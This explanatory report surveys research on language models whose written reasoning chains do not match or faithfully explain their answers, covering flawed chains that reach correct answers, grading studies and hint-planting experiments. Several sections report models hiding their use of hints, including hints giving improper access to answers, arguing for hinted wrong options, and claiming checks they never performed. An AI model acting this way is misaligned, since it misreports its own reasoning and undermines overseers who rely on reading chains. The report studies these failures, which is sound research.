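# Correct answers from incorrect reasoning in language models: STaR, faithful chain-of-thought and what they fix

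## What is reasoning inconsistency in a language model?

Reasoning inconsistency is a mismatch between the steps a language model writes and its final answer. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write a faulty argument and still give the right answer, or argue correctly and then give a wrong one. People read the steps to check whether the answer is well supported and to find out how the model reached it, and the mismatch makes both harder.

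A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute how likely each possible next token is. The software then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation. Anything the model writes before its answer therefore becomes part of the input it uses to compute that answer.

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* how much writing out intermediate steps can improve a model's answers. They placed a few solved problems before each new question. One question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 when the solved example gave only an answer. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Wei and colleagues called such steps a chain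 of thought. Other authors call them a "rationale" or "trace"; this report uses "reasoning chain", or just "chain", for all of these. Developers now train their leading models to write a long chain before replying, even without examples in the prompt.

The 2022 paper also started the habit of reading the chain as a view into the model. Wei and colleagues called it "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that suggests how the model might have reached its answer and where it went wrong, though they noted that a full account of the underlying computation remained an open question. Two of their experiments gave this reading some support. When the model wrote its steps after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no steps, and replacing the steps with a row of dots did no better. The content and position of the steps therefore affect accuracy on average, but these experiments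 don't show whether a particular chain produced a particular answer.

Later researchers have often assumed that a chain of thought is a true account of what went on inside the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought from mid-2024 to mid-2025. In about 22% of them, the method or a safety argument depended on this assumption.

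The term "reasoning inconsistency" comes from *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), which lists it among the major issues in complex reasoning and defines it as either a correct answer after an invalid reasoning path or a wrong answer after a correct one. *Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* (2023) adds a third type, in which the reasoning chain contradicts itself. Of the first two, a correct answer after invalid reasoning is more troublesome, because checking against an answer key catches only wrong answers.

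*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) measures how often checking only the final answer misses faulty reasoning. The study collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three leading models and recorded whether each final answer was correct and where the first false step came, if there was one. A checker that only compared final answers with the key would flag all 83 solutions with a wrong answer and none of the 24 in which a correct answer follows a false step. It would still score 0.888 out of 1 on the average of the share of faulty solutions caught and the share of clean ones passed, without examining any of the reasoning. A training method that keeps every solution with a correct answer would also keep those with false steps, which makes correct answers from flawed reasoning the more important half of the problem.

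### A worked example

*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026), a study of reinforcement learning, includes several such solutions by small models. In one of the problems, Jo is reading a 210-page book and has read from page 60 to page 90 in the past hour. The task is to find how many more hours she will need to finish the book at that speed.

The model's first line computes the pages left: 210 − 90 = 120. That is true, and the solution needs it.

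The second line is meant to give Jo's reading speed, but it subtracts in the wrong order and gets 60 − 90 = −30 pages. The arithmetic is correct, but a speed of −30 pages an hour would mean she was reading backwards. She went from page 60 to page 90 in the past hour, so she read 90 − 60 = 30 pages.

In the third line, the model divides the remaining pages by the speed and gets 120 / 30 = 4 hours. But it had just written the speed as −30, which would give 120 / (−30) = −4 hours. The model dropped the minus sign without any step that removes it.

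The answer, 4 hours, is correct. A program that checks the final number accepts this solution exactly as it would accept a good one.

### Soundness, faithfulness and plausibility

A chain is sound if every step is true and follows from what came before, and one bad step makes it flawed. Jo's chain is flawed from its second line on. This rule is strict, and many of the errors it counts are harmless. Yeadon and colleagues re-examined their 24 flawed chains with correct answers. In eight, the error was in a side exploration or the model corrected it. In seven, the error concerned a claim that the question did not need, and in another seven it was a slip in numbers or algebra that could not change the result. Only the other two chains lacked a valid argument for their answer.

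Researchers also disagree about whether a missing justification counts as an error. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted 131 flaws in a small model's mathematics solutions that reached correct answers. The largest group, 34, consisted of operations whose preconditions the model never checked, such as dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. Under Yeadon and colleagues' rule, a missing justification is an error only if the claim itself is false. The number of chains counted as flawed therefore depends on which rule the graders followed.

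A competent reader can judge whether a chain of reasoning is sound from the text alone. A chain is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper on language-processing systems in general, distinguishes faithful from plausible explanations and warns that confusing them is dangerous, because an explanation that convinces people but misdescribes the system may be the worst case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) cites evidence that users rely too heavily on plausible explanations even when those explanations are wrong.

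Papers use "faithful" in different senses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that work on hallucination uses the word for output that agrees with the user's input. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) call a chain faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for its conclusion, which is close to what "sound" means here. Barez and colleagues list soundness among four properties that are jointly necessary for a faithful explanation, but grant that it is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason incorrectly. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) separates faithfulness from correctness more clearly, stating that a chain with mistakes can be faithful and that a chain correct in every step can be unfaithful.

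All four combinations can end in a correct answer. For example, Barez and colleagues use the problem of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 and 12 centimetres. The hypotenuse is 13 centimetres, so the perimeter is 30 centimetres.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound** | The model writes √(5² + 12²) = 13 and 5 + 12 + 13 = 30, and gets 30 by those steps. | The model writes the same two lines, but the 30 came from memory. |
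| **Flawed** | The model writes, and really uses, the false rule "hypotenuse = longer leg + 1": 12 + 1 = 13, total 30. | The model writes that the hypotenuse is 16, then adds 13 without comment and gets 30. |

The two cells in the top row contain the same text, so telling them apart takes experiments on the model. Barez and colleagues cite a real example of the top right cell, from research that traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the result, it described the schoolbook method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

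The false rule at bottom left happens to work for this triangle and for one with sides 3, 4 and 5, but it fails for 6, 8 and 10. A chain like that is a faithful record of bad reasoning, and a teacher could use it to find the misconception.

Jo's chain belongs in the bottom row, but its column is less clear. Shu and colleagues classify it as unfaithful reasoning and speculate that the model writes such steps only to satisfy the prompt. The text proves only that the chain is flawed. But following the written steps exactly gives −4, so something else must have produced the 4, even if it was only a second mistake. Similarly, a hypotenuse of 16 would give a perimeter of 33, not 30. With the "longer leg + 1" rule, by contrast, the written steps do lead to 30, so the flaw is not evidence of unfaithfulness.

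### How a flawed chain reaches the right answer

Sometimes a second mistake undoes the first, as the lost minus sign does for Jo. In another problem that Shu and colleagues print, 10 of 25 pupils like maths, a third of the remaining 15 like science, and the rest like history. The question is how many like maths or history. The model calculates a third of 15 as 15 instead of 5, then 25 − 10 − 15 as 10 instead of 0. It adds this 10 to the 10 pupils who like maths and gets 20, which is correct. The written reasoning alone doesn't show whether the second mistake was lucky or the model got the right value some other way.

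A single error can also leave the final answer correct if the answer doesn't depend on what the model got wrong. Mang and colleagues give the case of a model that finds x = −5 where the true value is 5, on a problem that asks only for the absolute value of x. In another of their examples, the fraction 16/64 is reduced to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes, which gives the right result but has no basis in arithmetic. One of the two seriously defective chains in the physics study had this kind of error. The model had to count how many values in a problem about extra dimensions lie below 14, and it wrongly inferred that two of them were identical. The two values are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still correct.

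Flawed reasoning can easily lead to a correct answer when a question has few possible answers. With four options, a chain that has no bearing on the question will still reach the right one a quarter of the time. In the other defective physics chain, one part of the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model argued that the amplitude, a different quantity, decreases, and answered "down". The frequency does go down, because the mute adds mass. Researchers who study flawed chains try to keep such lucky answers out of their data. Yeadon and colleagues, for example, used only questions that require an exact answer.

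When a question is open-ended, a model can't get the correct answer by choosing among a few options, so it more likely used a shortcut or recalled the answer, bypassing the steps. Mang and colleagues use the term "Miracle Steps" for places where a muddled derivation suddenly produces the correct expression without support. To find their source, they had the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. Answers in the AIME competition, one of the benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the correct one only about 6% of the time. The correct answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems where the model had written a Miracle Step, compared with 63% of problems with other kinds of flaw. Mang and colleagues think answers memorised from the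 training text probably contribute. The test shows that the correct answer was often among the model's likely answers without any written steps, but it can't show whether the model remembered the answer or quickly calculated it without writing the calculation down.

Stronger models take shortcuts that are harder to spot. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models on problems from the Putnam, a very hard American university competition. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards, though its chain of thought contains no such examination.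 In a separate conversation, the same model judged this deduction obviously invalid.

The last route is a silent correction, in which the chain contains a wrong value but later uses the right one without comment, like the 16 that becomes 13. Yee and colleagues produced such cases deliberately by taking correct chains for school-level word problems, changing a number in a step that the answer depends on, and having the model continue from there. Sometimes the model wrote that there was a mistake and fixed it, and sometimes it simply continued with the right number. By the strict rule both chains are flawed, but only the first includes an account of the repair. All three models they tested recovered more often when the number was off by 101 instead of 1. With these larger errors, GPT-4 made more open repairs and fewer silent ones, while Claude 3 Opus made far more silent repairs and slightly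 fewer open ones.

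## How often does incorrect reasoning end in a correct answer?

Researchers measure this rate by giving a model problems with known answers, keeping the solutions whose final answer is correct, and having a person or another model check each step. The share of these solutions with at least one wrong step is the trace error, a measure that DeepMind researchers used in a 2022 experiment. It ranges from zero to over 90% across studies, largely because tasks and grading standards differ, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing both.

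### Arithmetic and logic puzzles in 2024

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning*, checked the reasoning steps GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote on six tasks. For sums and products, they had GPT-3.5 turn the written steps into equations and compared these with the correct ones. For school-level word problems (GSM8K) and three sets of logic questions, two authors read 200 solutions per task. They agreed on 96% of the 100 solutions that both read.

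When asked to add two six-digit numbers, GPT-3.5 gave flawed steps but a correct answer in 64.8% of its responses, and GPT-4 did so in 74.4%. On ProofWriter, where the model decides from a list of facts and rules whether a statement is true, false or unknown, the figure for GPT-3.5 was 28%.

These are shares of all responses, including those with a wrong answer. Bao and colleagues took the higher figure for GPT-4 as a sign that larger models may not solve the problem. But GPT-4 got nearly every sum right, so it had more correct answers that could follow flawed steps. Dividing by the number of correct answers gives the trace error, and on addition GPT-4 then does better than GPT-3.5:

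| Task | GPT-3.5, share of all responses | GPT-3.5, trace error | GPT-4, share of all responses | GPT-4, trace error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, six digits | 64.8% | 96% | 74.4% | 75% |
| ProofWriter (logic, three options) | 28.0% | 52% | 6.0% | 9% |
| LogiQA (logic, four options) | 11.5% | 26% | 1.0% | 2% |
| FOLIO (logic, three options) | 12.5% | 22% | 7.0% | 10% |
| Multiplication, three digits | 0.4% | 1% | 1.2% | 1% |
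| GSM8K (word problems) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Addition stands out because the models didn't need the steps. GPT-3.5 got 96% of the six-digit sums right when it gave only the answer, and 67% when it wrote out the addition digit by digit. When Bao and colleagues put random digits into GPT-4's steps, its accuracy fell by only 0.6 percentage points. On GSM8K, by contrast, GPT-3.5 solved 30% of the problems without steps and 75% with them, and none of the 200 solutions reached a correct answer through flawed steps. Multiplication mostly produced the opposite mismatch, correct steps with a wrong answer. This happened in 44% of GPT-3.5's responses, usually because the model failed to collect the partial products or added them incorrectly.

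The number of possible answers also matters. On ProofWriter, 38% of GPT-3.5's flawed chains ended in the correct answer, close to the one-third expected from guessing among three options. The share was 23% on FOLIO, 17% on LogiQA and zero on GSM8K, where the answer can be any number.

Whether reasoning counts as incorrect can depend on the grader, as one of the ProofWriter solutions shows. GPT-4 had to decide whether Charlie is furry. According to the puzzle, nice people are big, big people are rough, and anyone who is both nice and rough is kind. The model noted that Charlie is nice and big, then concluded that he is kind without establishing that he is rough. Its final answer was correct, and the missing fact follows from the rules in one step. Bao and colleagues counted the chain as flawed, but a more lenient grader might have accepted it.

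### Pronoun questions

*Self-Contradictory Reasoning Evaluation and Detection* used much simpler questions, in which the model only has to say which of two people a pronoun refers to. The researchers first tested GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus on 50 questions from each of three collections, using four prompt formats, which gave 1,800 responses. Their basic rate includes all three types of inconsistency they defined, not only correct answers after wrong reasoning. When the models gave the answer before the reasoning, this rate ranged from 2% to 60%. The 60% came from GPT-3.5 on a set where it answered 86% of the questions correctly. Claude 3 Opus's rate stayed between 2% and 12%.

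A larger round with GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B included two sets of 353 sentences about people in various occupations. In one set the correct answer fits American gender stereotypes about the occupations, and in the other it goes against them. Based on the published breakdown, GPT-3.5 gave a correct answer with wrong reasoning on about 54% of the first set and 26% of the second. A model that relies on stereotypes will be right more often in the first set, which may account for part of the difference.

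Most of the reasoning the researchers marked wrong was circular. In one example, an analyst walked to the cashier "because she needed to make a deposit", and the question is who "she" is. The model chose the analyst because the analyst was the one with a deposit to make. Nothing in that explanation is false, but it assumes what it should show. Without the circular cases, the rates would drop to about 9% and 2%. In this round the model gave its answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not have produced the answer. The researchers report a similar pattern in the smaller round when the reasoning came first.

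### Evaluations that grade whole solutions

Newer evaluations report two scores for the same solutions, one for the final answer and one for the answer and the reasoning together. The difference between the two scores is the share of solutions that reach a correct answer through reasoning the graders reject.

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a test, IneqMath, with 200 new problems by medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Olympiad inequality problems normally require a proof, which leaves no final answer to check. About half the IneqMath problems instead ask for the best possible constant, such as the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b. The others ask which sign, such as ≤ or >, belongs between two expressions.

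A model can often find the answer to such a problem without a proof. Setting a = b = 1 in the example gives 2 ≥ C, which suggests that C is 2. This answer is correct, but checking one pair of numbers doesn't prove that the inequality holds for all the others.

One model grader checks the final answer, and four more each look for one kind of flaw in the steps:

- a general conclusion drawn from a few trial values
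- a missing step or unsupported claim
- a rounded number where the argument needs an exact one
- a mistake in arithmetic

A solution counts as fully correct only if it passes all five. The table gives the results for some of the models, roughly in order of release. The GPT-5 scores come from AI4Math's public leaderboard for the test. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct answer | Correct answer and no flaw found | Share of correct answers with a flaw |
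|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% | 92% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% | 87% |
| o3-mini | 62.5% | 9.5% | 85% |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% | 92% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% | 76% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 47.0% | 29% |

Grok 3 mini had the most correct final answers of these models, but only 6% of its solutions passed a check of their steps. A ranking by final answers would put it above o3, although more than three times as many of o3's solutions passed.

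The high rates partly reflect a strict standard. Averaged over the models that Sheng and colleagues tested, 85% of all solutions had a missing step or unsupported claim and 60% generalised from trial values, but only 7% had an arithmetic mistake. So most of the flaws were gaps in the proof. The prompt had asked for rigorous steps, so marking these gaps down is fair. But the rates would be lower under the more lenient rule for missing justifications that Yeadon and colleagues used in the physics study.

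The gap has narrowed considerably. Flaws accompanied 87% of o1's correct answers, compared with 29% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 had a limit of 30,000 tokens per solution, though, while the other models in the table had 10,000. A higher limit raised o3's share of complete solutions from 21% to about 31%, still well short of GPT-5's 47%, and left o1's at 8%. Sheng and colleagues found that larger models gave more correct answers, but their share of complete solutions hardly rose. Missing steps were still GPT-5's most common problem, affecting 31% of its solutions, compared with about 60% of o3's.

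GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its score is old by the standards of late 2026. In the more recent physics study, the 24 flawed chains made up 16% of the 154 correct answers, and the two chains without a valid argument made up about 1%. The study's subject and grading rule differ from IneqMath's, so the drop from 29% to 16% doesn't show further improvement. Both results suggest that recent models reach most of their correct answers through sound reasoning, at least on problems of this kind.

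Research mathematics offers another way to grade reasoning, because the model has to deliver a proof. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the best model scored 6 out of 10 on a test called First Proof. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, paid experts met at Harvard for two days to grade the proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to repair, much as a journal accepts a paper with minor revisions. Some proofs were borderline, so the final scores are slightly uncertain. First Proof doesn't score final answers separately, so it can't measure the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning. Its graders would also forgive small omissions that count against a solution in IneqMath.

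### Can model graders find the flaws?

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so large evaluations like IneqMath use models to check the steps. Sheng and colleagues tested their graders on 80 human-labelled solutions. A single model that judged the whole solution at once agreed poorly with the human labels. The four specialised graders did much better. Three agreed with the labels on 91% to 96% of the solutions, and the fourth, which checked arithmetic, agreed on 71%. The arithmetic grader rejected only 7% of solutions in the main test, so its false alarms can explain little of the gap.

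Narrow questions also helped with the pronoun problems. GPT-4's F1 score was 25% when the researchers asked it only whether GPT-3.5's reasoning was inconsistent, and 52.2% when they asked about each kind of fallacy separately. F1 combines the share of flawed cases that the grader finds with the share of its flags that are right. Four student volunteers, given the same definitions and examples, scored 66.7%. The volunteers disagreed quite often with the researchers' labels, so part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a flaw.

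The researchers also tried a method that doesn't require judging the steps. They removed the conclusion from the reasoning, gave the rest back to the model, and checked whether it reached a different answer. This method scored only 21% on the same data. It misses the most common flaw, circular reasoning, because circular reasoning leads the model back to its original answer.

A chain of reasoning that reads well can also lead graders to accept wrong answers. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, asked models with no answer key to judge whether answers were correct, with and without the reasoning behind them. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small model, answered 500 factual questions and got 23.2% right. The same model then graded those answers, accepting 57.8% when it saw only the answers and 88% when it also saw the reasoning.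 With the reasoning, it accepted about 86% of the wrong answers.

Seeing the reasoning affected stronger graders differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 43% of the answers without the reasoning and 18.8% with it. It accepted far fewer incorrect answers, but it also rejected about 44% of the correct ones, up from 9%. Some of those rejected correct answers may have followed bad reasoning, though the published figures don't show how many. Strong graders could still be persuaded, since all of them accepted more answers when the reasoning came from DeepSeek-V3.1, a more capable model.

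To find out what affected the graders' decisions, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of each chain, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. With four false statements instead, it fell to 23.4%, so the interruption seems to have mattered more for GPT-4o than whether the statements were true. Falsehood had more effect on Qwen3-8B, whose rate fell from 91% to 61% with the true statements and to 47.6% with the false ones. When the true statements came at the end of the chain, GPT-4o's rate fell only to 39.2%.

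In these experiments, the graders had to judge answers without first working through the problem. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested the most relevant case. They asked a model to answer a question correctly but justify the answer with a wrong explanation, and not to hint that anything was wrong. They then showed the same model its response and asked whether it gave a correct answer with incorrect or misleading reasoning, to which the right reply is yes.

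The ten models averaged 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which means they answered yes about 79% of the time. GPT-4o scored 1.00 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.90, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 0.33 and GPT-5 scored −0.05, no better than chance. When both the answer and the explanation were supposed to be wrong, the average rose to 0.79. That fits the idea that a correct answer makes bad reasoning harder to notice, although a model could also have used the wrong answer as a clue.

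A "no" on this test is ambiguous, because the model may have overlooked the flaw or may never have written an explanation that was actually wrong. "Yes" was always the expected reply, so a model inclined to agree would also score high. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this tendency from real consistency. The samples were also small, and GPT-5's score had a standard error of 0.16.

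Their results for incomplete reasoning are even less encouraging. The models had to give a correct answer with an explanation that left out something essential, and then judge whether the explanation was incomplete. The average was −0.08, slightly worse than chance. Missing steps are the most common flaw in IneqMath, where the specialised grader for them agreed with people 96% of the time. That grader had detailed instructions for one kind of problem, whereas Mancoridis and Hitzig asked a general question about many subjects. A grader that does well on one task may therefore not work on another.

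Grading errors also matter more as models improve. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 correct solutions contain a real flaw, and a grader finds 80% of the flawed solutions but wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. It will flag 40 flawed solutions and about 48 sound ones. The measured rate will be almost 9% when the true rate is 5%, and more than half of the flagged solutions will be sound. When flaws are this rare, the flagged solutions should be checked again, as Yeadon and colleagues did with their 24.

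## Can a written chain of thought be trusted as an explanation of the answer?

Even a grader that caught every flaw in a chain of thought would show only whether the reasoning is sound, not whether the model used it to reach its answer. To find that out, researchers have to intervene. Some edit the chain and check whether the answer changes, and others add a hint to the question and check whether the chain mentions it.

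### Editing the chain

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the chains that a 175-billion-parameter model wrote on eight multiple-choice tests. They cut chains short, inserted mistakes, reworded the text or replaced all of it with dots, and then had the model answer. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in its chain, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. On this problem, the answer clearly depended on the written steps.

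How much the answer depended on the chain varied widely between tests. The model's answer without any steps differed from its answer after the full chain more than 60% of the time on the algebra test, but less than 10% of the time on three tests of school science. The model already got 96% of the easiest science questions right without steps, which left little room for the chain to improve its score. The dots didn't improve accuracy and rewording the chain made little difference, which suggests that the benefit came from the content of the steps and not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the phrasing. On most tasks, larger models relied on their chains less than smaller ones.

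In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini ran a related test on eleven newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using 30 problems. Saffarini altered chains of thought by changing the arithmetic, reversing a piece of logic, swapping a fact or deleting a step. Each model then had to give the answer the altered chain led to and, separately, its own answer from scratch. Overall, 56.1% of the trials counted as faithful. The newest models scored 67% to 69% and the smallest 35% to 42%, so here the more capable models did better. In about a fifth of trials, the model could repeat the corrupted reasoning on demand, but its answer ignored the error.

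Ignoring a planted error can save the correct answer, so it isn't necessarily a fault. But when Saffarini asked the models whether an altered chain contained a mistake, they found the mistake only 1.5% of the time, or 4.1% with a hint. It therefore seems unlikely that they had noticed the errors and deliberately corrected them. The percentages are rough because there were so few problems.

### Deleting one step

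In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from chains of thought by 16 models and asked for the answer again. On 486 medical exam questions, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 93.4% correctly, with about six steps per chain. Deleting a step changed its answer only 1.7% of the time, and Basu and Chakraborty call such reasoning "decorative".

That conclusion is too strong, because a model can lose one step and still reach the same answer. It still has the question and can work out the missing step again. The remaining steps also often contain the deleted step's result. In the cafeteria problem, deleting "23 − 20 = 3" leaves "3 + 6 = 9", which is enough to answer 9. In the study, writing out steps raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy on school-level word problems by about 55 percentage points, yet deleting any one step changed the answer less than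 4% of the time.

Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out redundancy with a calculation. Suppose a chain contains k independent routes to the answer, each sufficient alone. They reason that deleting a step can then change the answer at most 1/k of the time. When GPT-5.4 classified film reviews as positive or negative, deleting a step changed its answer 0.1% of the time, so they infer that it would need at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But if the rate is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1 divided by the rate, so GPT-5.4 could have at most 1,000 routes. Two would be enough, because a deletion can damage only one and the other still leads to the answer.

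The high figures also call for caution. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 88% of deletions on the film reviews, which Basu and Chakraborty take as a sign of genuine reasoning. When they showed it the review with only one sentence of its chain, it repeated its original answer 1.6% of the time. With two possible answers, random guessing would repeat the original about half the time. Perhaps the scoring program could not find a readable answer in many replies and counted them as changes. The same problem could have inflated the figures for other models.

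### Which steps matter?

A more careful method is to stop a chain at each step and let the model continue many times. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, did this with small Qwen models on mathematics problems, using 50 continuations from each point. They write V(s) for the chance that a continuation from point s ends in the same answer as the original chain, and Q(s, a) for that chance after the next step, a. The step's importance, or "advantage", is the difference:

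A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

They count a step as consequential if they can be confident that it changes the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points in either direction. In one geometry solution, the model wonders whether it made an error in setting up the problem, and later whether the error is in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look alike, but the first changed nothing, while the second led the model to find a sign error and raised the chance of the final answer, which was correct, from about 52% to 94%.

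Only about 2% of the smallest model's steps were consequential, and they were hard to identify from the text. Du and colleagues trained other models to identify them and examined the 0.5% of steps that these models rated most important. Among those steps, 55% to 60% were consequential when the solution's answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% were when it was correct. A reader trying to identify the step that led the model to a correct answer is therefore likely to guess wrong.

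The 2% isn't the share of steps that the model used, because a step can score zero even if the answer depends on it. This happens when the model would work out the intermediate result on every attempt, so writing it down doesn't make the final answer any more likely.

### Planting a hint

Editing a chain of thought shows whether the model uses what it wrote, but not whether it also used something it left out. Turpin and colleagues introduced a test for such omissions in 2023, which Cornish and Rogers (2025) describe and build on in *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1’s Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. Turpin's team suggested an answer in the prompt, or gave solved examples in which the correct option was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 shifted towards the suggested answers, but wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the suggestion or the pattern.

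Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to write long chains. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, and another hid the answer in data attached to the question. After checking that the hints influenced the answers, the researchers counted how often the chains mentioned them. Claude's chains did so 25% of the time and R1's 39%. For hints that involved improper access to the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

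In another experiment, Anthropic trained a model with rewards for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The model learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most versions of the experiment it mentioned them in under 2% of its chains of thought. It often argued for the wrong option instead. Rewarding correct answers to hard mathematics and coding problems raised the rate of mentions at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

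These rates depend heavily on the details of the test. In Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), R1 described the influence of a cue such as the professor's opinion 59% of the time. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young found 74.8% for R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young's hints were more explicit, the version of R1 may have been different, and the grader may have been more lenient.

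Young tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions, using hints that all pointed to wrong answers. The hints changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint in their chain of thought in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. Models acknowledged hints involving improper access to the answer 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged hints claiming they had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time.

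The overall rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 graded the chains, but 82.6% when a keyword search did the first pass and three other models judged the rest. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The results differ partly because it's unclear what should count, since a chain can mention a hint without relying on it. In one case from another test, R1 worked through a contract-law question, reached option B by legal argument, and added that the attached data confirmed it. Claude 3 Opus judged that the chain relied on the hint, and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 judged that it didn't. Both readings are reasonable, and there is no way to tell from the text which is right.

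Some products show users only the reply that follows the chain. In a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B referred to it in 93% of its chains and in none of its replies.

### When the hint is correct

When a model follows a wrong hint, readers can often tell, because the answer is wrong or the argument for it is strained. When the hint is correct, the model can take the answer from it and write a sound argument that shows no sign of the hint. That chain belongs in the sound but unfaithful cell of the earlier table.

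Cornish and Rogers compared the two situations on 445 logic puzzles about the order of several objects. Their strong hint was a developer's note that the correct answer was (A). The note was right for 146 puzzles and wrong for 299. They recorded whether R1's chain mentioned the note, and whether it included any rechecking or consideration of other arrangements.

| | No hint | Correct hint | Wrong hint |
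|---|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the hint | n/a | 1.4% | 94.6% |
| Chain includes rechecking | about 62% | 45.2% | 99.7% |

R1 had solved 444 of the 445 puzzles without any hint, so it didn't need the note, which may be why only two chains mentioned a correct one. But the drop in rechecking suggests that the correct note still affected how R1 worked. R1 appeared to check less carefully, though the note didn't change its answer.

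In 2026, researchers compared correct and incorrect hints across thirty models, including ten each from the Claude and GPT families. They counted only cases in which a model switched to the hinted option, where the hint was more likely to have affected the answer. All thirty models acknowledged correct hints less often than incorrect ones, by a median of 34 percentage points.

The true gap is probably smaller. A correct hint can change an answer only if the model was wrong without it, and strong models get few of these questions wrong, so for most of them the comparison rests on 14 to 63 questions from one test and 11 to 83 from another. On a second try without a hint, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also correctly answered about 15% of the questions it had first got wrong, and Claude Opus 4.1 about 31%. When a hint is present, such a switch can be mistaken for unacknowledged use of it. After the researchers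 dropped every question that a model got right in any of five attempts without a hint, the median gap fell to 19 points.

The grading also favoured wrong hints, because a chain counted only if it relied on the hint as well as mentioning it, and reliance is hard to establish when the chain contains a valid argument for the same answer. Counting mentions alone gave a median gap of 21 points. Applying both corrections might shrink the gap further. For many of the newer models, the researchers could read only a summary of the chain, which may leave out a passing mention of the hint.

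Even so, the direction was the same for all thirty models under either correction. A likely reason is that a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own reasoning, so the model has to address the conflict in its chain of thought, whereas a correct hint fits the argument and the model can write a complete solution without mentioning it.

### Ordinary questions

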